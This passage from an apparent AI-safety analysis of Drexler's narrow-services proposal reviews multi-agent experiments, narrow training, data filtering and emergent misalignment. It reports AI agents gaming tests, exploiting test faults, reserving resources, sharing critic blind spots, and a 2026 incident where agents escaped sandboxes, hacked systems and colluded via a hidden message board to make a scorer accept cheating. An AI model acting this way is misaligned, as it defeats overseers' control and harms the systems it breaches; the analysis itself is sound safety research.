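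This rules out a hidden plan that develops inside the model from call to call, but not a tendency that is present in every call because the parameters are the same each time. The CoinRun player headed for the right-hand end of each level without needing to remember the previous one. Suppose a coordinator has a slight bias towards larger experiments, and each weekly plan includes 1 per cent more computing than the laboratory currently uses. If the laboratory always approves the plan, its computing grows by about 68 per cent in a year, even though no call lasts more than a few minutes and the model keeps no memory between calls.

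Such a bias is less dangerous than a strategy. A model with a strategy would request less this week if that made people trust it more next month. A model with only a bias requests slightly more every time, and anyone who plots the requests can see the pattern. To follow a strategy without memory, a model would have to predict its behaviour in other calls and accept a worse result in the current call for a better one later. Training discourages this if developers score every call separately.

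Memory makes it much easier for a model to follow a strategy over many calls. A research coordinator needs a record of past experiments, and that record can also hold a plan. A model that writes itself notes and reads them later can pursue a goal for months, as a person with amnesia could with a good diary. Drexler accepted in 2023 that some tasks need lasting memory, and recommended keeping it in a form that people can interpret and audit.

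People can read and edit a written record, but that advantage may not last. The 2023 open agency paper relied on plans being written descriptions rather than a network's internal activations. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler expects models to increasingly pass each other internal vectors instead of words, because vectors carry more meaning. He hopes that well-defined interfaces will still let people monitor and constrain the parts. But a coordinator that keeps its notes as vectors would be much harder to check than one that writes in English.

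Prompts can also supply a goal. Language models learn from text by people who want to live, gain power and finish what they started, and from stories about machines that want the same things. Drexler wrote in 2023 that, depending on its prompt, such a model can "readily role-play as (and hence become)" a system that pursues goals or proposes plans for world conquest. He called this far from reassuring. A model that lacks goals in one use can therefore be given them by a different prompt.

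If an instruction such as "keep improving the laboratory's results" appears at the start of every call, the goal lasts as long as the instruction does. People can at least see and change it. It is harder to notice a role that the model picks up from other material, such as a project log that reads like the story of a researcher whose work is under threat. Drexler replies that such patterns depend on context and are easier to modify than a basic drive. That seems right, but developers still have to find the contexts that matter, and how reliably a model keeps to its assigned role is a separate empirical question.

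Training on long tasks is the most serious challenge to the argument. Drexler's reassurance in 2023 rested partly on the fact that models had learned mostly by prediction. Companies now also train models with the tools and repeated cycles they will use at work, as OpenAI does with Codex. The boundary between calls to the model matters less if the reward comes only when the whole task is finished.

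Suppose a model can use a call either to complete a small step worth 1 unit or to write careful notes that are worth nothing now but save 3 units of work in a later call. The model learns to complete the step if developers score each call, but to write the notes if they score the whole project. A laboratory wants a good researcher to write such notes, but the model has also learned to use each call to benefit later ones. The same training could teach it to reserve computers it may need, or to describe its progress in a way that keeps the project going.

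Drexler objects that a reward is only a signal for adjusting parameters, and that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all. This is a fair reason to doubt that a research model would care about anything after its project ends. It is less reassuring about the model's behaviour during the project, because training has favoured whatever kept the work on track to succeed.

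The period over which developers score a model's work matters more than the length of each call to it. A model trained on six-month projects may learn to protect a project for six months, and the scoring doesn't reward it for protecting anything afterwards. But a laboratory may start the next project with the same model, the same record of past work and a standing instruction to improve on the last result. Most of what could carry a goal from one project to the next then remains in place, even though the first project has formally ended.

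## Experiments comparing single agents with systems of divided roles

Experiments can measure how much a system loses when its work is divided, and how much it depends on the component that divides the work. Several groups have given the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents with separate roles. Nearly all of these teams run a general-purpose language model in every role. The results are therefore mainly evidence about Drexler's later defence, which puts general models into bounded roles, and much weaker evidence about his original picture of narrow services.

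The main difficulty in these comparisons is that a team of agents tends to write far more than a single agent does. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model usually answers better if it can write more of them first. Unless both sides can use the same number of tokens, the team may win only because it used more.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

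The broadest comparison comes from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- three agents that worked alone, whose outputs a final step joined without checking them
- three agents that debated with one another
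- three agents under a coordinator
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the agents

All the arrangements had the same prompts and tools, and matched reasoning budgets that averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
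| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

In financial analysis, the coordinator could send one agent to read regulatory news, another to read company filings and a third to assess the effect on operations. In Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse than the single agent. In one example, the single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the blocks and crafted it in three turns. A team treated researching the recipe and checking the inventory as separate jobs, although neither needed an agent, and used up its budget on messages.

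A research project includes both kinds of work. Reading twenty papers about duplicate documents is like the financial task. Designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the result is more like the Minecraft task, because each step depends on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiply 17.2 times in teams of isolated agents and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that failures caused, based on the text of each run. The rate of failed tasks changed far less. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time and teams of isolated agents 63.0 per cent, which is about 1.2 times as often. A coordinator did catch some kinds of mistake. Single agents lost track of earlier facts at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for teams with a coordinator.

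The study's rule of thumb is that adding agents helps when a single agent solves fewer than about 45 per cent of the tasks and hurts when it solves more. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, so the overhead of coordination outweighs the gain. In 15 of 16 further cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But each case had only 20 tasks, and the threshold is uncertain. It is the ratio of two fitted effects. The effect of adding agents is indistinguishable from zero, and the other effect loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

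### Giving both sides the same budget

Teams of agents have outperformed single agents by much more in comparisons that did not match their budgets. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a research system in which its model Claude Opus 4 leads a group of agents that run the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. For example, when asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

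Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 per cent gain comes from a different test, so token use may not account for 80 per cent of it. The correlation also does not show how well a single agent would do with as many tokens as the team.

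Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made the matched comparison for questions that require several linked facts. They begin with a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

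where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader of the full material does at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

In the experiments, the single agent and the teams had the same budget of thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Debate, the best of the five team designs, scored 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens the results were nearly equal, at 42.6 per cent for the single agent and 42.3 for the best team. Teams were clearly ahead on average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully.

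The theorem assumes a reader that makes full use of the material it is given, which real models do not. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the material's tokens with random ones, and a chain of agents working in sequence then beat the single agent. A long research log full of failed runs may confuse a model in a similar way, so a worker with a short, clean brief may do better than an agent that has to read the whole log. The theorem also doesn't cover workers that run experiments, because they add information that was not in *C*, although a single agent could run the same experiments.

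Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45 per cent rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They published their analysis plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that alone could use the tools, and a policy adviser. The team's token limit was based on how many tokens the single agent had used. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44). It also scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted it would do better. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

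The team of agents had a serious flaw, however. The orchestrator planned without seeing the exact descriptions of the tools, and when it ordered changes to records, the database agent executed only about a quarter of those orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it, so how much the flaw affected the results is unknown. Drexler recommends limiting the information each component receives, but in this case limiting the orchestrator's information probably did harm.

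### Weakening the coordinator or the workers

Swapping the models inside a team is a more direct way to look for a core than comparing one agent with several, because that comparison doesn't show where the team's ability lies. If general problem-solving is concentrated in the coordinator, a weak coordinator should lower the team's performance far more than weak workers do.

Kim and colleagues did this for web research, with a strong and a weak model from each of three companies.

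| Strong and weak model | Strong in every role | Weak coordinator, strong workers | Strong coordinator, weak workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

Weak workers reduced performance slightly more than a weak coordinator did in all three model families. The differences are small, and the paper is inconsistent about the baseline for the all-strong Claude team, which one chart gives as 32 per cent instead of 43. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the coordinator supplies nearly all the ability. They also don't support the use of narrow workers, since the strong workers were general models too.

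Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, found a larger role for the coordinator. In their system, a manager model splits a job into subtasks and sends them to identical agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On 36 desktop tasks, a small model working alone solved 9. With copies of that model as workers, the system solved 12 under the weakest manager and 21 under the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus as manager and different models as workers, it solved between 16 and 24. Changing the manager therefore affected the result about as much as changing the workers.

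They also compared two managers on four full benchmarks, this time with a more capable model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the worker throughout.

| Benchmark | One agent | Qwen as manager too | Opus as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks (369) | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Web navigation (300) | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| Varied web tasks (609) | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% |
| Long web tasks (200) | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

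On the long tasks, nearly all of the gain came from the arrangement of manager and workers, since a manager no stronger than its workers achieved it. On the other tasks, a stronger manager mattered more, but it never added more than 6 points. The manager passes both rough tests for a core, because replacing it with a weaker one lowered success on every benchmark and because it decides what the workers do. But the drop is modest when the workers are capable, and the workers pass the replacement test too. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the manager has a lasting goal, since its job ends when it delivers its summary.

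The most informative result comes from Koh and colleagues, who varied how often the manager could revise its plan on the 36 desktop tasks. The small model solved 9 tasks with no manager, 10 with a plan that could not change, 17 with up to 5 edits, and 21 with up to 10. Splitting the job in advance added one task, while responding to what the workers found added eleven more. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since the manager often revises the plan by having a worker try again. Even so, the result counts against the hope that a fixed script could direct the work.

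### What the coordinator contributes

Some of what a good coordinator does is bookkeeping. *OrchBench* (2026) compares the plans of a strong and a weak model in a simulation, and finds that a major source of the gap is whether the plan passes each result to the agents that need it. An ordinary program could check for missing handovers if the plan lists which subtasks depend on which. In *SwarmBench* (2026), coordinators' performance fell the most when the researchers withheld descriptions of what each worker model could do, and people can write such descriptions. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner splits the task without knowing which workers are available, and a separate matcher assigns the parts. This supports the view that assigning work is the easiest part of coordination to keep narrow, but none of these measures makes the planner narrow.

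A system can also do without a coordinator. Large teams need many turns to coordinate, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. By their formula, a team of ten would take about 157 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which nobody assigns jobs. Agents publish findings to a shared store, read what others have published, and carry on if a member fails. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. In web research, the share of correct answers that relied on a key document only another agent had identified rose from 9 per cent with two agents to 24 per cent with eight.

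This is a counterexample to the claim that combining work requires a central judge. But every agent in the system is a copy of the same language model and can choose its own next step. The design removes the component that directs the others and leaves every agent with general problem-solving ability. Under the rule that a trained model counts as one component wherever it appears, the whole system still depends on one component, the shared model.

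### How divided systems fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the records of unsuccessful teams. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises an early version, in which expert readers examined 150 tasks in five software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

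Five of the types concern specification and design, as when an agent ignores its role or the terms of the task, and these made up about two-fifths of the failures. Six concern coordination, as when an agent fails to pass on something another agent needs, and made up about a third. The other three concern checking, including stopping too early and approving bad work, and made up a little over a fifth.

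Most failures therefore came from how people or agents defined the work and handed it over. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and better orchestration, but these were not enough. They argue that better models won't be enough either, because a badly organised group of capable individuals can still fail. That may be right, but a single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too soon, so the counts don't show how many of these failures came from dividing the work.

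### People working in short, isolated turns

Earlier, between 2018 and 2020, the research non-profit Ought studied whether many people could solve a hard problem if each worked briefly on a small part and nobody saw the whole, an approach it called factored cognition. In its relay programming trials, a programmer worked on a puzzle for a few minutes and then handed the code and notes to someone new. That person had to spend part of a short turn working out what others had tried, and could easily inherit a bad approach.

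Ought later switched from producing answers to judging arguments, with each judge seeing only a small part. In 2020 it reported that judges could expose some false claims by finding an implausible step, but it had not shown that the method was reliable. The trials are a useful check on the theory because every participant was a general problem-solver, so any difficulty came from isolation and handovers. Narrower workers would have had more trouble.

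Language models made such experiments much cheaper. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought split questions about scientific papers into smaller steps for a model. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent in describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about language-processing papers. Good decomposition clearly helps with this kind of work. But the researchers found it by examining failures and rewriting the steps, so people decided how to divide the work, and they did so for a fixed task.

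### Experts inside one network

The translation network that Drexler cited against Ngo is a mixture-of-experts network, which Shazeer and colleagues described in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). For each token *x*, a small gating network gives every expert a weight, and the output is

*y* = *G*₁(*x*)*E*₁(*x*) + *G*₂(*x*)*E*₂(*x*) + … + *G*ₙ(*x*)*E*ₙ(*x*),

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *G*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. All but a few of the weights are zero, so adding experts need not raise the cost of each token much.

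The experts in a mixture-of-experts language model usually don't specialise in fields such as chemistry or law. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found no obvious assignment of experts by topic in the model Mixtral, which used them in similar proportions for biology and philosophy papers. The choice of expert followed syntax more closely, and tokens such as the indentation in computer code often went to the same experts. In *OLMoE* (2024), Muennighoff and colleagues found more specialisation by subject and vocabulary in another model, so how experts specialise depends on the model's design and training.

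These networks are good evidence that the component that assigns work can be very simple. The gate in the 2017 design is little more than one layer of weights and is not a general problem-solver. But it works because the gate and the experts are trained together, and no expert can do a job by itself. Drexler's example shows that learned ability can be divided efficiently, but it does not show that it can be divided into services.

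### Critics that share a model

Drexler's open agency model relies on critics to find faults in other models' plans. Extra critics are most valuable when they make different mistakes. Suppose three critics each miss 20 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of flaws will get past all three. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 10 per cent of flaws will get through, however many critics with that blind spot are added.

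Real models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Some of the difference may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

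Copies of one model can still usefully check each other's work. In the Google and MIT study, the coordinators that halved the loss of earlier facts generally ran the same model as their workers. A fresh reading catches slips that the model makes only some of the time, such as a dropped fact or a contradiction, but is much less likely to catch a misconception that all the copies share. If a model fails to predict that a filter for near-duplicates will delete worked sums, three copies of it will probably approve the filter.

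Using different models helps somewhat, but the evidence on capability indicates that the most capable models, which a laboratory would most want as critics, may be the ones whose errors agree most. This is a difficulty for Drexler. Giving the critic different evidence may help more than using a different model. For example, a critic that inspects the filtered data can see that the sums are missing, even if it would have approved the written plan.

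### Problems that arrive ready-made

All of these benchmarks supply the task, and nearly all supply a way of scoring the result. The experiments therefore do not test how well a system chooses a question or decides whether a test measures the right thing, the jobs for which critics of task-by-task research expect general judgement to matter most. A system that used leaked test problems to score 100 per cent would receive full credit, and one that stopped to question the test would usually gain nothing.

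*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in a very large run at a leading AI company, the researchers chose which variant of the problem each group of agents received, moved agents between problems and used Codex to transfer insights between groups. People did much of the top-level coordination, and nobody attempted the same work with a single agent.

A fair test on scientific work would be demanding. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes comparing systems on the same tasks under budgets fixed in advance, with the same model family, tools, data and evaluation, and counting human time among the resources used. In that design, someone has already chosen the tasks. To test whether a system needs a general component to choose them, experimenters would have to give it a field of research rather than a list of questions, then judge results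 that nobody could specify beforehand.

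## Evidence on confining a general model to one task

Most of the teams in these experiments were general models given different instructions. A prompt that tells a model to check results limits what it is asked to do, but the same model could just as well plan the project. Developers who want a more tightly bounded service can try to remove the abilities it doesn't need, or train it on its task and hope it then behaves like a specialist.

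A service can be bounded in its behaviour without being bounded in its ability. For example, a translation model might never write malicious software even though it could, and anyone who gets hold of it may be able to change its behaviour. If the model knows nothing about software, its ability is bounded as well. Drexler's 2019 case for narrow services relied on both kinds of bound.

### Skills that need broad training

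The simplest way to get a narrow service would be to train a network on only one task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when this works in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Citing Drexler's report, they suggest that a collection of narrow tools might be easier to control than general systems. But they also observe that the most competent AI systems in any field are now general.

The main experiment uses an artificial task. Each example contains a string of 64 zeros and ones and a signal that selects one of five problems. In each of the four simple problems, the network must determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. Each simple problem uses different positions. The fifth problem combines the other four, so its answer depends on all 16 positions.

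None of the 40 networks trained on the combined problem alone learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the four simple problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, typically within 200 million examples. The number of possible combinations gives some idea of how much the simple problems help, since there are about 635,000 ways to choose four places out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network can apparently solve the simple problems in its first layer and combine the answers in its second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the combined problem less often, 19 times out of 40, and much more slowly.

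Judging experiments may resemble the combined problem, because catching a mistake such as the deleted sums requires several skills at once. If a network must learn each skill before it can learn to combine them, training it only on judged experiments could fail, however many examples the laboratory collected.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra problems that helped also covered a limited range, since all of them were components of the hard one. A judging service might likewise need programming and statistics but no Roman history. But nobody has a list of the skills that good research judgement depends on, and training on almost everything is a convenient way to include them.

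### Skills spread across a network

Drexler could accept broad training, because he separates the development of a service from its use. Developers could train a general model and deploy only the part that does one job. Cutting out that part would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether pruning (deleting neurons) could confine a network to one task. They trained small networks on two unrelated families of odd-or-even problems, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family. Even when they had deleted as many as they could without hurting performance on the first family, a little retraining often restored some of the network's skill at the second. The two skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others.

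A further round of training largely solved the problem. The researchers trained a network on the first family alone, with a penalty that pushed it to concentrate its work in fewer neurons. They then could not recover its skill at the second family at any level of pruning. This supports Drexler's claim that a penalty on resources removes irrelevant abilities, at least in a tiny network whose two tasks are unrelated.

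The results for a real language model were less encouraging. The researchers compared three ways to make a small model specialised in Python programming: pruning a general model with a billion parameters and then retraining it, training a small model from scratch, and *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Pruning needed the least data for a given size and accuracy. But after moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. If the model's Python ability had been in a separate set of neurons, random deletion should have done much more harm.

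The pruned models were smaller and predicted Python well, but Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the models could do. A small model can still be general, so the experiment shows a way to reduce the number of parameters but leaves open whether the pruned models were narrow.

Michaud and colleagues end with two accounts of general ability. It may consist of many separate skills, in which case developers should be able to copy the relevant ones into a competent specialist. Or it may come from a single unified algorithm, and then a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make. In the project on duplicate documents, the first account is a fairly good fit for a service that writes programs. The second seems to fit better for the ability to suspect a leak, which draws on whatever knowledge happens to be relevant. The experiments do not show which account is correct.

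### Leaving a subject out

Removing one subject from a model has proved easier than confining a model to one subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and discarded 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version added a small classifier, which used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

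The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder of two tests of the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When a finished model has been made to forget a subject, retraining on that subject usually restores the knowledge within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted such retraining through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

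In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) attempted a finer separation, removing medicine from the training data while trying to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens because a useful document may contain only a sentence or two of medical material. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

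It was also easier to train this model to decline questions outside its competence. After training to decline medical questions, it declined them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it declined few ordinary requests. A model trained with whole documents removed declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The result helps Drexler's case because a collection of specialists needs to recognise work that belongs elsewhere.

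Knowledge removed by filtering can be restored, but doing so takes substantial retraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining a filtered model on the withheld data, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, left no measurable gap between it and an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made restoration harder by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as a filtered one to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical articles. These experiments mostly address the risk that an outsider downloads a model and alters it. In automated research, the laboratory may have a service that retrains the others, and that service could restore a missing subject during its normal work.

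A more basic limit is that the filtered models could still use facts they were given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A research service has to read papers, programs and records of past experiments, any of which could supply what its training left out.

Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective as models grow, because a very capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from a search tool. Their largest model was small by current standards.

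These filtering experiments each removed one subject from a broader model. A coding service that knows no medicine can still plan a project or write a persuasive report. To confine it to coding by filtering, developers would have to identify and remove everything else without removing anything that coding depends on. General problem-solving would be especially hard to remove, because models don't learn it from any particular set of documents. Filtering a coordinator's training data, as Drexler suggests, is therefore a practical way to limit its knowledge, but there is no evidence that it would make the coordinator a narrow problem-solver.

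### Two models with the same outputs

Training a model from scratch for every service would be expensive, so developers would rather start from a finished model and make it forget what the service doesn't need. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why this can mislead developers. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, even on Korean text.

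The two models now behaved alike, but when the researchers retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. It had kept knowledge that no test of its outputs would reveal. This is a problem for any plan to certify services by testing them, because a service can fail every test of a forbidden skill and still be able to learn it with a little training.

A new network trained to copy the same outputs lacked this hidden advantage. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed an unwanted ability in a model and distilled the result into a fresh network, which kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one slowly. They also tried partly scrambling the old network's weights instead of starting from scratch. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. It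 needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

The method did less well on an existing model with two billion parameters. Removing knowledge related to weapons lowered its score on a broad test of academic subjects by an average of 4.88 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. If they are right, companies with more data could do better, and distillation is a promising way to turn suppression into real inability. But Lee and colleagues used it to remove chosen abilities and did not try to build a specialist in one task.

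### When narrow training spreads

Companies usually specialise a model by fine-tuning it, or training the finished model a little further on examples of one task. Drexler expected optimisation to sharpen a system's focus if it penalised unrelated abilities, but ordinary fine-tuning includes no such penalty. It can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to complete computer programs with insecure code. They found by accident that the models then gave broadly misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such a model can still refuse a directly harmful request, so the training had not simply switched off its safeguards.

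Researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can produce it. One form of fine-tuning that adds only a tiny set of adjustable weights to the network is enough.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The strongest cases were among models with more than 200 billion parameters, and severity rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). Twelve models are too few to establish a size threshold, but the low count should not reassure laboratories much, because they would probably want a large model to coordinate their research.

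Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave worse answers to prompts whose internal representations had been closer to that data before fine-tuning. They tested 822 prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the harmful data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

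The form of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues compared training on advice with training on the same material rewritten as code, the code versions produced misalignment rates 52.5 per cent lower on average. They reject the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil character, because a prompt for such a character doesn't produce a similar pattern of distance. They also found that a correction derived from a model trained on insecure code worsened a model trained on bad medical advice. A laboratory therefore can't count on one detector or remedy for every fine-tuned service.

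The measurements may be unreliable. Li and colleagues used a language model to score the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, further training could switch the models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. Bad behaviour does spread in these experiments, but how much it spreads depends on details unrelated to values.

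### Preventing the spread

Stopping training early is the simplest way to prevent fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping in time avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Where developers could not inspect intermediate versions of a model, training it in smaller steps removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance. Another approach tries to keep the effects of training narrow by penalising the fine-tuned model when its outputs drift from the original model's.

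These remedies only help a developer who tests more than task performance. A coding service's score will keep rising after its other behaviour starts to deteriorate, and a team that sees the service as a coding tool has little reason to test it on anything else.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three other common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, following the bad training with good training, and using training prompts that openly request the bad behaviour so that the model connects it with the request. All three reduced misalignment on standard tests, but the misalignment could return in full when a prompt resembled the original training data.

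Suppose that 1 general test prompt in 500 resembles the training data closely enough to trigger the behaviour. A test with 200 prompts then has a 67 per cent chance of containing none of these (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), so the service will probably pass. But it may receive triggering prompts constantly in its daily work, because that work usually resembles its training data. Passing a test made of general prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the service is safe in use.

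### Why a fine-tuned service is not a separate thing

Suppose a laboratory uses one model for all six roles in the duplicates project and fine-tunes it to write better code. The reward is the share of automatic tests that its programs pass, and the model learns to exploit faults in the tests. Li and colleagues list this kind of cheating during training among the established causes of emergent misalignment. Because the same model also judges the experiments and chooses the next one, the fine-tuning changes those services too, although the laboratory thinks it has changed only the coding service.

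Keeping a separate copy for each role would protect the judging service from this particular change. The coding copy would still have general abilities, though, and its training would still have altered its behaviour beyond coding. A log file or an unusual request could put it in a situation very different from any that anyone had tested.

The misaligned answers in these studies are strong evidence against assuming that training a model on one task changes only how it does that task. They don't overturn Drexler's whole position, though. Most of the harmful training sets were deliberately bad, and nothing in the studies suggests that fine-tuning on good examples usually corrupts a model. The misaligned answers also came in response to separate prompts, so they don't establish that a model had acquired a goal that lasted from one task to the next.

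Data filtering may be a poor defence here. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on text with toxic material removed were not consistently harder to turn towards bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but less well for general tendencies. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and expect that their results may extend to text that encourages misalignment, though they did not test this.

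### Agents that left their task

An incident in July 2026 showed that a bounded task does not by itself keep an agent within bounds. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the models' tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

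The agents also did not stay separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own isolated environment. They worked together partly to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July. Their report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did that week than of how the behaviour developed.

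A test that ends with a score is a clearly bounded task, and an agent trying only to raise its score needs no goal beyond the test. Shah had conceded in his exchange with Ngo that a service with a bounded goal would seize extra resources if it found a way. The incident also fits Drexler's warning about collusion. OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to one research model, and Drexler expected similar systems that communicate freely to collude most easily.

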